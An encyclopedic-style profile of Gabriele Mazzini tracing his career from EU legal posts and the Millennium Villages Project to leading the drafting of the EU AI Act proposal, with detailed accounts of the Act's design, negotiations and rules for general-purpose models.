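# Gabriele Mazzini: from lawyer to lead drafter of the EU AI Act to MIT fellow

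## Education and early career, to 2017

Gabriele Mazzini is an Italian lawyer who led the drafting of the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He worked at the Commission from August 2017 to July 2024 and holds research affiliations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He has since argued publicly against much of the law that grew out of his draft. He said in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview with Spence on a venture investor's website, that the Act goes further than necessary. By September 2025 he wanted the EU to stop it or substantially change it.

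The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Mazzini explained the categories in IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview with a business school professor in June and July 2024. The law bans some uses, such as social scoring that ranks people by their "trustworthiness". It permits high-risk systems, for instance in hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, if they meet set requirements and pass a conformity assessment before going on sale. Most of the Act's provisions concern these systems, which also account for most of the burden on companies. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. The final text also includes rules that were not in the Commission's proposal for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

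Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, write the first text of a law like the AI Act. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can both amend it. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single version, which becomes law only if Parliament and Council both adopt it. As a regulation, the AI Act binds people and companies in every member state directly, without the need for national laws to implement it. The process took just over three years, from the Commission's publication of the proposal on 21 April 2021 to final adoption in May 2024. Because the drafters of a proposal have no vote on later changes, Mazzini can be credited with the 2021 text but only partly with the 2024 law.

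### Law degrees and the EU institutions

Most public information about Mazzini's life before 2017 comes from short biographies that conference organisers and institutes have posted. Several share whole phrases, which suggests a common source, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the details are correct. The IESE interview supports part of this account, but its details presumably came from Mazzini too.

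Mazzini has a law degree from the Catholic University in Milan and a doctorate in Italian and comparative criminal law from the University of Pavia, according to *Gabriele Mazzini*, a biography from MIT Connection Science, a research group with which he is affiliated. He also has a master of laws (LLM) from Harvard Law School and is qualified to practise in Italy and New York. None of the biographies dates the degrees or bar admissions, but IESE Insight reports that he took a break from EU service in 2009 to pursue a master's in the United States, which gives an approximate date for the LLM. The biographies are the only sources for the Italian degrees and the bar admissions. They list no training in computer science or engineering.

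His first EU posts came before Harvard. He worked at the Court of Justice from 2001 to 2003 and in the European Parliament's Legal Service from 2004 to 2009, according to the European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a speaker page from his time at the Commission and the only source with exact years for these posts. The IESE interview also has his EU career beginning in 2001 and breaking off in 2009. The MIT biography says he served in "the European Parliament, Legal Service and the Court of Justice", which leaves unclear whose legal service is meant, since the Parliament, Council and Commission each have one. The Angel Summit page lists "European Parliament, Legal Service" with a single pair of dates, so the post was at the Parliament.

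His work at either institution is much less clear. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law and decides disputes about it. Lawyers on its staff may assist a judge, research national law or translate judgments, and no biography specifies which of these jobs, if any, he had. The Parliament's Legal Service advises members and committees on legal questions, including amendments to Commission proposals, and represents the Parliament in court. In about eight years at the two institutions, he would have seen how EU legislation is handled after the Commission has finished drafting it. It is unknown whether any of his work there concerned technology.

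### The Millennium Villages Project

Mazzini lived in the United States from 2009 to 2017 and spent five of those years at the Millennium Villages Project, according to the European Angel Summit. The project was a development programme in rural Africa led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University.

The biographies differ on his position at the project. MIT Connection Science lists him as Associate General Counsel, as do *Gabriele Mazzini* from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, and *Gabriele Mazzini*, an interview by the accounting firm EY. The interview adds that he was based in New York. The OECD's speaker page, *Gabriele Mazzini*, describes him as "a senior executive" at the project. Euroconf's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024), the programme of a February 2024 conference at Harvard, doesn't mention the project and lists only "several positions in the private sector in New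 York". Associate General Counsel is the most specific and most frequent description, and is probably his formal title; "senior executive" may be a looser description of the same job.

An associate general counsel normally ranks just below the general counsel, an organisation's chief lawyer. No source describes Mazzini's duties in the role. It is also unclear who employed him, since Columbia's Earth Institute launched the project while a separate non-profit, Millennium Promise, raised money and supplied what it calls the "operational platform". A programme with foreign donors and sites in ten countries would have needed agreements with governments and funders, but no source links Mazzini to a particular agreement.

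Sachs wanted the project to show that poor villages could meet the Millennium Development Goals, the targets the United Nations set in 2000 for cutting extreme poverty, hunger, disease and child deaths by 2015. He had directed a UN study of how to reach the goals, and he wanted to show that delivering a package of known remedies all at once could achieve them at a price rich countries had already promised to pay. The project began in 2005 with a five-year plan, later extended to ten years. By the end of 2006 it had 14 sites in ten countries of sub-Saharan Africa, and it expanded ten of the sites to cover between 25,000 and 80,000 people each. Staff subsidised fertiliser and improved seeds, built clinics and schools, trained teachers and community health workers, handed out bednets against malaria, and extended roads, power and mobile coverage.

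Money came from private donors, governments and aid agencies. The financier George Soros gave $50 million in 2006, the largest single contribution at the time, according to Synergos' *Millennium Promise Alliance*. Planners estimated that meeting the goals would cost between $101 and $127 per person per year, and the project aimed to contribute $60 of that. *The Millennium Villages Project* (Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, 2018), the evaluation at the end of the ten years, found that the project's average on-site spending per person per year fell from $66 in the first half to $25 in the second because philanthropic support fell. Governments, other donors and the villagers made up part of the gap, and total spending fell from $132 to $109. These figures leave out salaries and overheads at Columbia and Millennium Promise, so they would not include a legal office in New York. If Mazzini finished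 a one-year LLM around 2010, his five years fell mostly in the second half, when the project had less money and the emphasis moved from paying for goods and services to strengthening local systems.

Estimates of the project's total cost are rougher. Eran Bendavid, a Stanford researcher who commented on the evaluation, put it at about $600 million, according to Stanford Medicine (2018). That equals $120 per person per year for 500,000 people over ten years, and Millennium Promise says the project reached more than 500,000. The estimate therefore probably includes spending by governments and villagers as well as by the project.

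People disputed for years whether the money achieved much, largely because the project began without a comparison group. Its leaders argued that earlier trials had already shown that the individual remedies worked, and that they had too little money to engage with villages they were not helping. But without a comparison group, nobody could separate the project's effect from the general improvement in many African countries at the time. An early project report treated before-and-after changes as the project's impact. A 2012 paper overstated the project's progress on child mortality relative to the national rural trend, and the project's researchers withdrew the comparison after outside critics found that the time periods did not match.

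For the final evaluation, Mitchell and colleagues tried to fix the study's design retrospectively. They used maps and older health surveys to pick five villages in each country (nine in Senegal) that had resembled the project's core villages before it began, then surveyed households in both groups in 2015. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 measures and significantly worse on none. Skilled staff attended 91% of births, against 69% in the comparison villages. Of every 1,000 children born alive, 62 died before the age of five, against 85. Mineral fertiliser was used by 66% of farming households, against 33%. But 60% of people in both groups lived on less than $1.25 a day, and the project had no measurable effect on poverty as measured by consumption, although households did own more assets. Of the 31 measures that had a target, ten met it, 16 missed it, and five were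 too uncertain to judge.

There are reasons to be cautious about the favourable numbers. They come from a paper that Sachs co-wrote, and they cover only the core areas, with about 6,000 people each, where the project did most. No one had surveyed the comparison villages before 2015. The team lacked health survey data to match on for only three sites, in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, and these had the largest estimated effects, so poor matching may explain some of the gain.

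The consultancy Itad evaluated a later site in northern Ghana, which the British government helped to fund. This outside team had a better starting point because researchers chose the comparison villages at the outset, in 2012. They followed 755 project households and 1,496 others every year until 2016. In *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* (2018), Itad said it believed this was the first independent impact evaluation of the approach. *Aiming High and Falling Low* (Masset, García-Hombrados and Acharya, 2020) reported small improvements on some of the goals and none in monetary poverty, undernutrition or child mortality. Itad also doubted that the benefits would last and that the project was cost-effective.

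Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) replied from the project's side in *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project*. They pointed out that the Ghana site ran for less than five years, the first two or three of which went largely into building. They added that a single site gives noisy estimates, so a result that is not statistically significant does not prove there was no effect. Both points are fair. They also conceded that the Ghana study's design was stronger in one respect, its baseline data, and that all four of them had worked on the project or its evaluation. The two studies still disagree on child mortality, but neither found that the villagers became less poor.

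Other critics objected to the idea more than to the statistics. The economist William Easterly saw the project as a return to paternalistic aid. *The fog of development*, a commentary on the final evaluation, cites the complaint that a centrally planned basket of goods ignored local customs and constraints.

### Start-ups and the turn to technology policy

In the United States, Mazzini also worked with early-stage companies in emergency communications and smart energy. He "collaborated" with them according to MIT Connection Science and "helped advise" them according to EY, while IESE Insight describes him as working in tech start-ups. None of the three sources names a company or gives dates, so the scale of this work is hard to judge. In the IESE interview, he credits the start-ups, and life in the United States generally, with giving him an entrepreneurial outlook that is uncommon in EU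 institutions.

He has given more weight to Africa when explaining why he went into technology policy. He told IESE Insight that the Millennium Villages Project was "where I developed an interest in technology and policy." He told EY that he had seen first-hand how technology can help with social problems in developing countries, and that this made him want to work on technology policy when he joined the Commission in 2017. The project's evaluations can neither confirm nor contradict what he told EY, because they measured the whole package at once, and digital technology was a modest part of it. Mitchell and colleagues list 27 examples of the project's work, of which three are digital: computers and communications in schools, electronic health records, and mobile and internet coverage. Household phone ownership in 2015 was almost the same in project and comparison villages, at 72% and 69%.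 But a tool could seem useful to him in a clinic or a school without the effect showing up in village averages. His statement to EY was also about his own motives, and he made it in 2024 or later, after the AI Act had made him well known.

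## Joining the Commission and drafting the AI Act proposal, 2017 to 2021

Mazzini joined the European Commission in August 2017, when AI "wasn't even a buzzword yet", he told EY. The Commission had no plans for a general law on AI at the time. He said in the same interview that he "grew into the role" of lead author. According to the European Angel Summit, he contributed to AI policy from April 2018, when the Commission adopted its first general policy paper on AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*.

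That paper was a communication, a statement of policy without legal force. It covered investment, AI's effects on jobs, and ethical and legal questions. The European Commission also promised in it to report on what new digital technologies meant for existing safety and liability rules.

Under a 1985 directive on product liability, a producer had to compensate people injured by a defective product even if the producer had not been careless, but the injured person had to prove the defect and its link to the injury. Both are hard to prove when software is difficult to inspect or changes after sale. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on liability and new technologies, with two formations. The one that dealt with the 1985 directive was dominated by stakeholders and never published an official report. The other, which consisted mainly of academics, did publish one, and the Commission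 used it as a basis for its February 2020 report on safety and liability. It is unclear how much of this work Mazzini did himself, but he was writing about the same questions at the time.

### The paper on AI and EU law

Mazzini told EY that he spent several months of intense research on "a comprehensive paper on the intersection between AI and EU law", and that this left him ready when politicians asked for legislation. He told Spence that by 2019 he had spent "years" on AI's legal implications; he had been at the Commission for about two years by then.

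The paper is almost certainly "A System of Governance for Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in *Digital Revolution* (2019), edited by the law professors De Franceschi and Schulze. The book grew out of a conference in Mogliano Veneto, Italy, on 19 and 20 April 2018, less than a week before the Commission adopted its communication. Mazzini's chapter is the only one in the part on the Commission's approach to AI. He still cited it four years later in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (2023), an article he wrote with the researcher Filippo Bagni.

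The chapter approaches the governance of AI through law that already exists. Mazzini takes four branches of EU law in turn and examines how AI fits into each:

- Product safety. He considers a "risk of tension" between this body of law and AI, and how safety relates to risk.
- Product liability. He discusses what counts as a defect, who has to prove it, and the "later defect" defence, which lets producers escape liability for defects that arose after they released the product. A system that goes on learning after sale makes that defence awkward.
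- Consumer protection. Courts judge many commercial practices by their effect on an "average consumer", a yardstick that fits poorly when software tailors an offer to one person. He also covers information duties and fair contract terms.
- Personal data. This takes up some 20 of just over 50 pages. He asks whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers the inferences and predictions that AI systems produce about people. He then goes through the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and ends with the disputed question of whether people have a right to an explanation.

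An official who starts from these four branches is likely to see a new AI law as a way to fill gaps. The 2021 proposal fits that description, although it drew mostly on the first branch. The Commission left the data protection questions, which make up the longest part of the chapter, largely to the GDPR.

### From the 2019 mandate to the White Paper

The decision to legislate came from well above Mazzini. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the introduction to the 2021 proposal, presents the law as fulfilling that commitment. Within the 100 days, the Commission published only a White Paper, a document that sets out options and asks for comments, on 19 February 2020.

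Mazzini co-authored the Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, according to the European Angel Summit. The paper aimed to promote the use of AI and address its risks, and much of it concerned funding and research. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), for instance, include a public-private partnership in AI, data and robotics.

The White Paper suggested binding requirements only for high-risk AI. An application would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way likely to create significant risks. As an exception, AI used in recruitment would always count. The White Paper listed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. The 2021 proposal kept much the same requirements but replaced the two-part test with a list of specific uses.

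The public consultation drew 1,215 responses. In October 2020 the European Council, where the heads of government meet, called for a clear determination of which AI applications were high-risk. The same month the Parliament adopted a resolution that included the full text of a regulation it wanted the Commission to propose. The Commission wrote that it had taken this resolution into account.

### The design of the proposal

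The April 2021 proposal banned four practices. Two were forms of manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm: subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people vulnerable because of age or disability. The others were social scoring by public authorities and police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. The police ban had exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children and preventing terrorist attacks.

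The proposal classed a system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, or if it had a purpose listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Separate transparency duties applied to chatbots, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. A system could fall into both categories, so a chatbot that interviewed job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to make clear that it was a machine.

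Under the proposal, all other AI systems, such as spam filters, faced no new duties. Their providers could follow the high-risk rules voluntarily (Library of Congress, *European Union*, 2021).

In *EU AI Act*, slides for a talk to the association digitalswitzerland, Mazzini (2025) called this design "99% product legislation". It was modelled on the New Legislative Framework, a template the EU uses for toys, machinery and medical devices. Under this framework, legislators write requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. A manufacturer that follows the resulting harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, sometimes with an outside body, and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities check products afterwards and can order a company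 to fix or withdraw them.

Manufacturers of toys and medical devices containing AI would check the new requirements as part of the assessment they already had to do. Cars and aircraft come under an older kind of EU product law, so the proposal would not apply to them directly. The Commission would only have to take the proposal's requirements into account when it next wrote rules for those sectors.

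The 99% figure is a fair description of the text, though not a literal count. Mazzini and Bagni confirm that most of it deals with high-risk systems. Mazzini describes the rest as "simple rules" on prohibited and limited-risk AI, except for the complex rules on biometric identification. The whole proposal rested on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, but the limits on police use of biometric identification also needed a second legal basis, the EU's power to protect personal data.

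Product law has a weakness when applied to AI. It developed around physical hazards, which engineers can often measure. A hiring tool may instead harm people by discriminating, and there is no agreed test for how much unfairness is acceptable.

### A CV-screening tool under the 2021 text

If a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks candidates for interview, then under the 2021 proposal the company is the "provider" and an employer who buys the software is the "user".

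The proposal's definition of AI covered logic-based and statistical methods as well as machine learning, so even a fairly simple scoring program could count as AI. Recruitment software that met the definition would be classed as high-risk, because Annex III included systems for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications". *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), a post on the legal blog Regulating for Globalization, quotes this wording and gives the Commission's reason, which was that such systems "may appreciably impact future career prospects and livelihoods". Mazzini defended the classification to Spence by pointing to Amazon, which had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after the tool learned from past applications, mostly from men, to mark down women's CVs.

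The provider then has to meet seven requirements, set out in Articles 9 to 15:

1. Risk management. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, such as the rejection of qualified older applicants, reduces them, tests the tool, and repeats the process for as long as the tool is in use.
2. Data. The training, validation and test data have to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and the provider has to examine them for bias. This is the rule aimed most directly at a case like Amazon's. To detect and correct bias, the provider may even process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary.
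3. Technical documentation. Before sale, the provider writes up how the tool works and how it was built and tested, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it complies.
4. Record-keeping. The tool logs its operation automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened.
5. Information for users. The employer gets instructions that explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is, where it is likely to fail and how to interpret a ranking.
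6. Human oversight. A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, resist the temptation to trust it automatically, and disregard or override its ranking.
7. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The tool has to perform consistently and withstand errors and attempts at manipulation.

The company also needs a quality management system. It can then carry out the conformity assessment itself, since the proposal required no outside body for any Annex III area except biometric identification. If the company follows harmonised standards, authorities presume that the tool meets the requirements those standards cover. Once the company has signed a declaration of conformity, attached the CE mark and entered the tool in a public EU database, it can start selling the tool. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

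The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500.

After the sale, the employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls. The provider collects data on how the tool performs and reports serious incidents, including malfunctions that breach laws protecting fundamental rights. A national authority can demand the documentation, and in some cases the source code, and can take the tool off the market.

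The proposal set three bands of fines. The highest, for prohibited practices and poor data governance, was up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Breaches of the other requirements could cost up to €20 million or 4%, and giving authorities false information up to €10 million or 2%. A vendor with a turnover of €1 billion that trained its tool on badly biased data would risk a fine of up to €60 million. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk up to €30 million for the same breach, although member states had to consider the economic viability of small providers when setting penalties.

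The 2021 text offered little direct help to an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected. It gave applicants no right to complain to an authority or demand an explanation, leaving them to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law. Regulating for Globalization described the high-risk classification of such tools as appropriate, but the proposal as far from sufficient to protect workers.

### The aims he later described

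Mazzini listed his "original objectives & ideas" for the Act on the same slides, dated 22 August 2025. He wanted to be "grounded & humble", act on proper evidence, build on what already existed, focus on the overall framework and governance, keep the scope limited but flexible, and think ahead to implementation. He summed this up as "less is more". By then, more than four years after the proposal, he had become a critic of the final law, so he had a reason to remember the draft as modest. The 2021 text is better evidence of how far he and his colleagues acted on these aims.

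It supports him most clearly on existing law. Besides the product rules, the drafters made special arrangements for banks, which use AI to score borrowers. Mazzini and Bagni explain that a bank that complied with banking law on internal governance would automatically meet the proposal's requirement for a quality management system, and financial supervisors would do the market surveillance. But the European Central Bank objected in December 2021 that its role as a banking supervisor did not allow it to act as a market surveillance authority, and the Council later changed the text to say so.

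The evidence on scope is more mixed. The European Commission described the proposal as "limited to the minimum necessary requirements", and the large majority of AI systems would have faced no new duties. The Commission could add uses to Annex III without a new law, though only within the eight areas, which matches the "flexibility" on Mazzini's slide. But the proposal defined AI broadly and covered uses from schools to border control. Mazzini told Spence that the Act is "perhaps too broad" because it covers so many industries at once. His own draft was already broad, although Parliament and Council later added to it.

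There was less evidence than his list suggests. The Commission had consulted widely and written an impact assessment, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that reviews such assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion in December 2020 and didn't approve a revised one until March 2021. In the memorandum, the Commission also justified intervention where concern "can reasonably be anticipated in the near future", so the drafters meant to act on some risks before there was much evidence that they caused harm. Mazzini's slides list limited expertise and few uses of AI in the EU among the challenges of regulating it, and both made evidence harder to find.

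The proposal gave companies two years to prepare, but its design depended on harmonised standards that nobody had yet written for its requirements. Mazzini told IESE Insight that relying on standards, without going into technical detail, left developers room to innovate. It also meant that a small vendor of hiring software could not tell from the law alone how representative its data had to be. Even without that detail, the proposal was long, with 85 articles and nine annexes.

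### Architect and lead author

On his slides, Mazzini calls himself "Architect & Lead Author" of the proposal. EY and Spence use almost the same words, and IESE Insight calls him "chief architect and lead author". The European Angel Summit, in a biography from his time at the Commission, more modestly describes him as having "designed and co-drafted" the proposal. These descriptions all come from Mazzini or from hosts introducing him, so they don't confirm one another. "Lead author" and "co-drafted" differ little, since a lead author normally has co-authors.

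He was team leader for the AI Act at DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. A team leader coordinates the officials working on a file but ranks below the head of unit, the director and the director-general, and cannot approve a proposal. Other departments and the Commission's Legal Service also comment on a draft before it goes to the commissioners.

The law firm Allen & Overy's *European Union* (2021) found that the published proposal "differs substantially" from a draft that had leaked the week before. One change is relevant to the hiring example. According to Regulating for Globalization, the published text explicitly mentioned self-employed and platform workers, which the leaked draft had not. It is unclear who asked for the changes or whether Mazzini agreed with them.

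The College of Commissioners, the 27 politicians who head the Commission and share responsibility for its proposals, formally adopted the text on 21 April 2021. Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, presented it that day, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence*.

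"Lead drafter" is therefore a reasonable description of Mazzini's role. Calling him the "architect" would overstate it, because he worked with material that others had supplied. The product-law template was already in use across the EU, and the requirements for high-risk systems draw heavily on ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the Commission had appointed. His most distinctive contribution was probably helping to combine these pieces into a single law, and his work on AI and existing EU law had prepared him well for that.

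## The negotiations and his departure, 2021 to July 2024

Mazzini stayed on as team leader after the Commission published the proposal, while Parliament and the Council rewrote it. In *The EU's AI Act*, a podcast from the browser maker Brave, he called the Commission a "facilitator" in this phase and said he had advised the two institutions on reaching a deal. The OECD's speaker page describes him as "the principal advisor during the legislative negotiations".

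The Commission has no vote, but its officials suggest compromise wording in the trilogues, and the Council can adopt an amendment the Commission opposes only if all the governments agree. Politicians and senior officials do most of the talking in these sessions. A team leader would normally prepare the Commission's side and handle the technical meetings in between. No source records what Mazzini argued in any session or attributes a compromise to him. In Diplo's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024), a talk to diplomats and businesses in Geneva, he said the negotiations had kept him from working on a parallel AI treaty in Strasbourg.

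### The Council's text and the Parliament's

In the Council, a working party of national officials went through the proposal under the successive presidencies of Portugal, Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic. The governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022. According to Mazzini's 2025 slides, the general trend was to narrow the definition of AI, the bans and the high-risk category, with more emphasis on innovation and simpler compliance. For example, the Council removed statistical methods from the list of techniques that made software count as AI. It also exempted systems in the Annex III areas if their output was purely accessory to a decision. But it extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies.

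The governments also wanted more freedom for their police and security services. Mazzini told Diplo that the Commission had excluded military AI from its proposal but had not mentioned national security, because the EU treaties already leave that to the member states. The governments insisted on an explicit exclusion and got one after an intense debate.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties led the work, and three others contributed. The committees moved in the opposite direction on the definition, the bans and the high-risk category, and put more weight on privacy and other rights. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places without the exceptions for police. It also wanted to class the recommendation systems of the largest social networks as high-risk, and to make organisations assess the effect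 on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

Both sides got part of what they wanted. The final Act has eight bans instead of the Commission's four, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The police kept their exceptions for live facial recognition, and some systems in the Annex III areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk.

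The Commission's proposal had put the list of AI techniques in an annex that the Commission could update without a new law, but the negotiators deleted that power. After leaving the Commission, Mazzini told Aurora Live's *AI Regulation* (2024) that this change made the Act less future-proof.

### How general-purpose models came in

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. The definition of AI in the Commission's 2021 proposal already covered such a chatbot. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's podcast interview *How can we reach international consensus on AI regulation?*, Mazzini explained that the drafters had started from the OECD's definition and added "content" to its list of outputs to include software that produces text. The proposal's transparency duty for chatbots would also have applied. But the proposal had no rules for the underlying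 model, such as GPT-4, because obligations depended on a finished system's purpose.

A company that built a CV-screening tool on GPT-4 would therefore have been responsible for the whole tool, including training data it had never seen. OpenAI would have had no obligations to that company under the proposal unless OpenAI itself sold a high-risk system.

The Council's text had a few provisions on general-purpose AI systems, which the governments had discussed before ChatGPT appeared, but it left the detailed requirements to a later Commission act. Parliament's June 2023 text went much further. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes it as the first version to take full account of the new models. The paper's account of Parliament's reasoning draws on Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament. Parliament wanted to look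 at the whole chain from model to product, so that developers would find faults such as language biases early, whatever the model was later used for. Better documentation would also help people understand how the finished systems worked.

This is a good argument where one faulty model underlies thousands of products, but Mazzini doubted that it justified separate rules. He asked on the Brave podcast whether lawmakers wanted rules for a type of technology "as opposed to how this technology is used". His own draft was based on regulating use. Regulating the models themselves also created a new problem with open-source models, which developers publish for others to use and modify. When the law covered only finished products, he said, it hardly mattered whether a manufacturer's components came from open or closed sources, because the manufacturer was responsible for the result. Now the negotiators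 had to decide what to require of developers who published their models for free.

They were also under political pressure. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Parliament's term was due to end in spring 2024, and the Commission's later that year. Mazzini later blamed "enormous time pressure" for the way lawmakers added the new rules, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which cites his interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ.

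His slides show four trilogue meetings between July and December 2023. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects, and Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that resisted Parliament's approach. The negotiators announced a deal on 8 December, after a 36-hour final round.

### The two tiers

The compromise applies to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. It sets basic duties for all of these models and further duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.

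| | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Technical documentation, including computing resources and energy use; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content | All the basic duties, plus model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity |
| Open-source models | Exempt from the first two duties, but not from the two related to copyright | No exemption |

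Mazzini explained on the podcast that the exemption exists because open models are supposed to be transparent already. The rules entitle the company with the CV-screening tool to information from OpenAI about GPT-4's capabilities and limits, which it needs for its own conformity assessment.

Deciding which models belonged in the upper tier was harder. The Act defines them by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Sorina Teleanu, who had read the whole text for Diplo, told the Geneva meeting that this definition left her "completely lost". She asked how a model could exceed the most advanced ones, and whether that meant the most advanced yesterday, today or tomorrow.

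The negotiators added a numerical threshold that is easier to apply. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers).

Mazzini told IESE Insight in summer 2024 that they had to find a criterion "very quickly" and that computing power was "the only somewhat clear" one. He said President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which used the same measure, "played a key role in our thinking". The order's threshold was 10^26, ten times the EU's, so the EU's rules could cover models that the order did not.

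His interviewer asked why they hadn't used the size of the model or of its training data. Mazzini answered that computing power can stand in for both. Engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters would reach the threshold with half as many tokens.

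The formula supports his answer about size and data, but it doesn't show that computing power measures risk. Developers can learn to get more out of the same computing power, and a smaller specialised model could be more dangerous in one field than a large general one. To address this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, a power Mazzini called "crucial" because a model that seemed large two years earlier no longer did. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using other criteria in an annex, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that may qualify.

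The new chapter also changed who enforces the law. The Commission had planned to leave enforcement to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them. For general-purpose models, the final Act gives enforcement to an AI Office inside the Commission, supported by the scientific panel. An advisory forum represents companies and other interested groups. Mazzini told Diplo that these additions made the system more complex, and that the office would need to recruit people with a scientific background. Providers can use codes of practice, drawn up under the Commission's supervision, to show that they comply.

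### From the deal to the published law

The December deal still needed formal approval. The member states' ambassadors backed the text on 2 February 2024, ending fears that Germany, France and Italy might block it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council on 21 May. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *Connected* (2024), and the Act came into force on 1 August.

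The act's deadlines ran from that date. Under the text adopted in 2024, the bans would apply from 2 February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and most of the rest from 2 August 2026. Manufacturers of regulated products with high-risk AI would have another year.

### What he said in public while in office

Mazzini gave several talks and interviews in the months around the final votes. The one with the Ralph Bunche Institute at the City University of New York is undated, but it was probably recorded in March 2024. He places Biden's order in the previous year, and his host mentions that the EU had adopted the Act "this past week".

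The host asked whether AI might extinguish human life. Mazzini said he was "very skeptical" of such claims and that the Commission had never considered the possibility when drafting the Act. The drafters had thought about concrete harms to individuals, such as an unsafe medical device or a biased system for assigning children to schools. He worried that public discussion of extinction distracted people from these risks and from AI's benefits.

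He thought the warnings came from reputable scientists and from industry leaders who also asked for tight controls. He thought people should take the scientists' concerns seriously, although other scientists disagreed with them. He suspected some companies, which he did not name, of wanting a "regulatory moat", such as a licensing system that would make it harder for competitors to release models.

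His description of the 2021 draft is accurate, since nothing in it addressed loss of control. But the law Parliament had just approved includes rules on systemic risk, and its preamble lists help with making chemical or biological weapons and unintended problems in controlling a model among those risks. His suspicion about motives doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company may gain from a correct warning. He himself said the subject needed further study.

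When the host asked about the next challenge, Mazzini pointed to the number of digital laws the EU had passed in five years, which some in industry called a "tsunami". He wanted the EU to work out how these laws fitted together, because overlapping rules create uncertainty and may fail to protect anyone.

On the Brave podcast, recorded between the December deal and its ratification, he was more optimistic. He said he was "overall positive" about the next five to ten years and not too concerned about the risks, partly because the GDPR already protected people against some abuses of AI. He thought most companies had accepted that some regulation was coming and disagreed mainly about what kind. The responsibility of getting such a complex law right had sometimes kept him awake. He said he had shut himself in at home for about two weeks to work out the structure of the whole Act, and then shared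 the writing with "a couple of other colleagues".

At the Diplo session on 29 April 2024, Mazzini said that the rules on general-purpose models did not fit the Act's risk-based structure. Gstrein and colleagues make the same point, explaining that a model without a specific purpose is hard to place in a category based on purpose. Diplo's machine-made transcript of the session has obvious mistakes, so Mazzini's exact words are uncertain, but his main points are clear.

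When an audience member asked about competitiveness, Mazzini replied that every regulation is a burden, and that the EU had accepted this one because it did not want AI systems to discriminate or medical devices to be unsafe. In return, companies would get a single set of rules for the whole EU market. He defended some of the law's vagueness as a result of relying on technical standards, which are easier to change than legislation. But although he was still an official working on the file, he added that too much of the unclarity came from the negotiating process.

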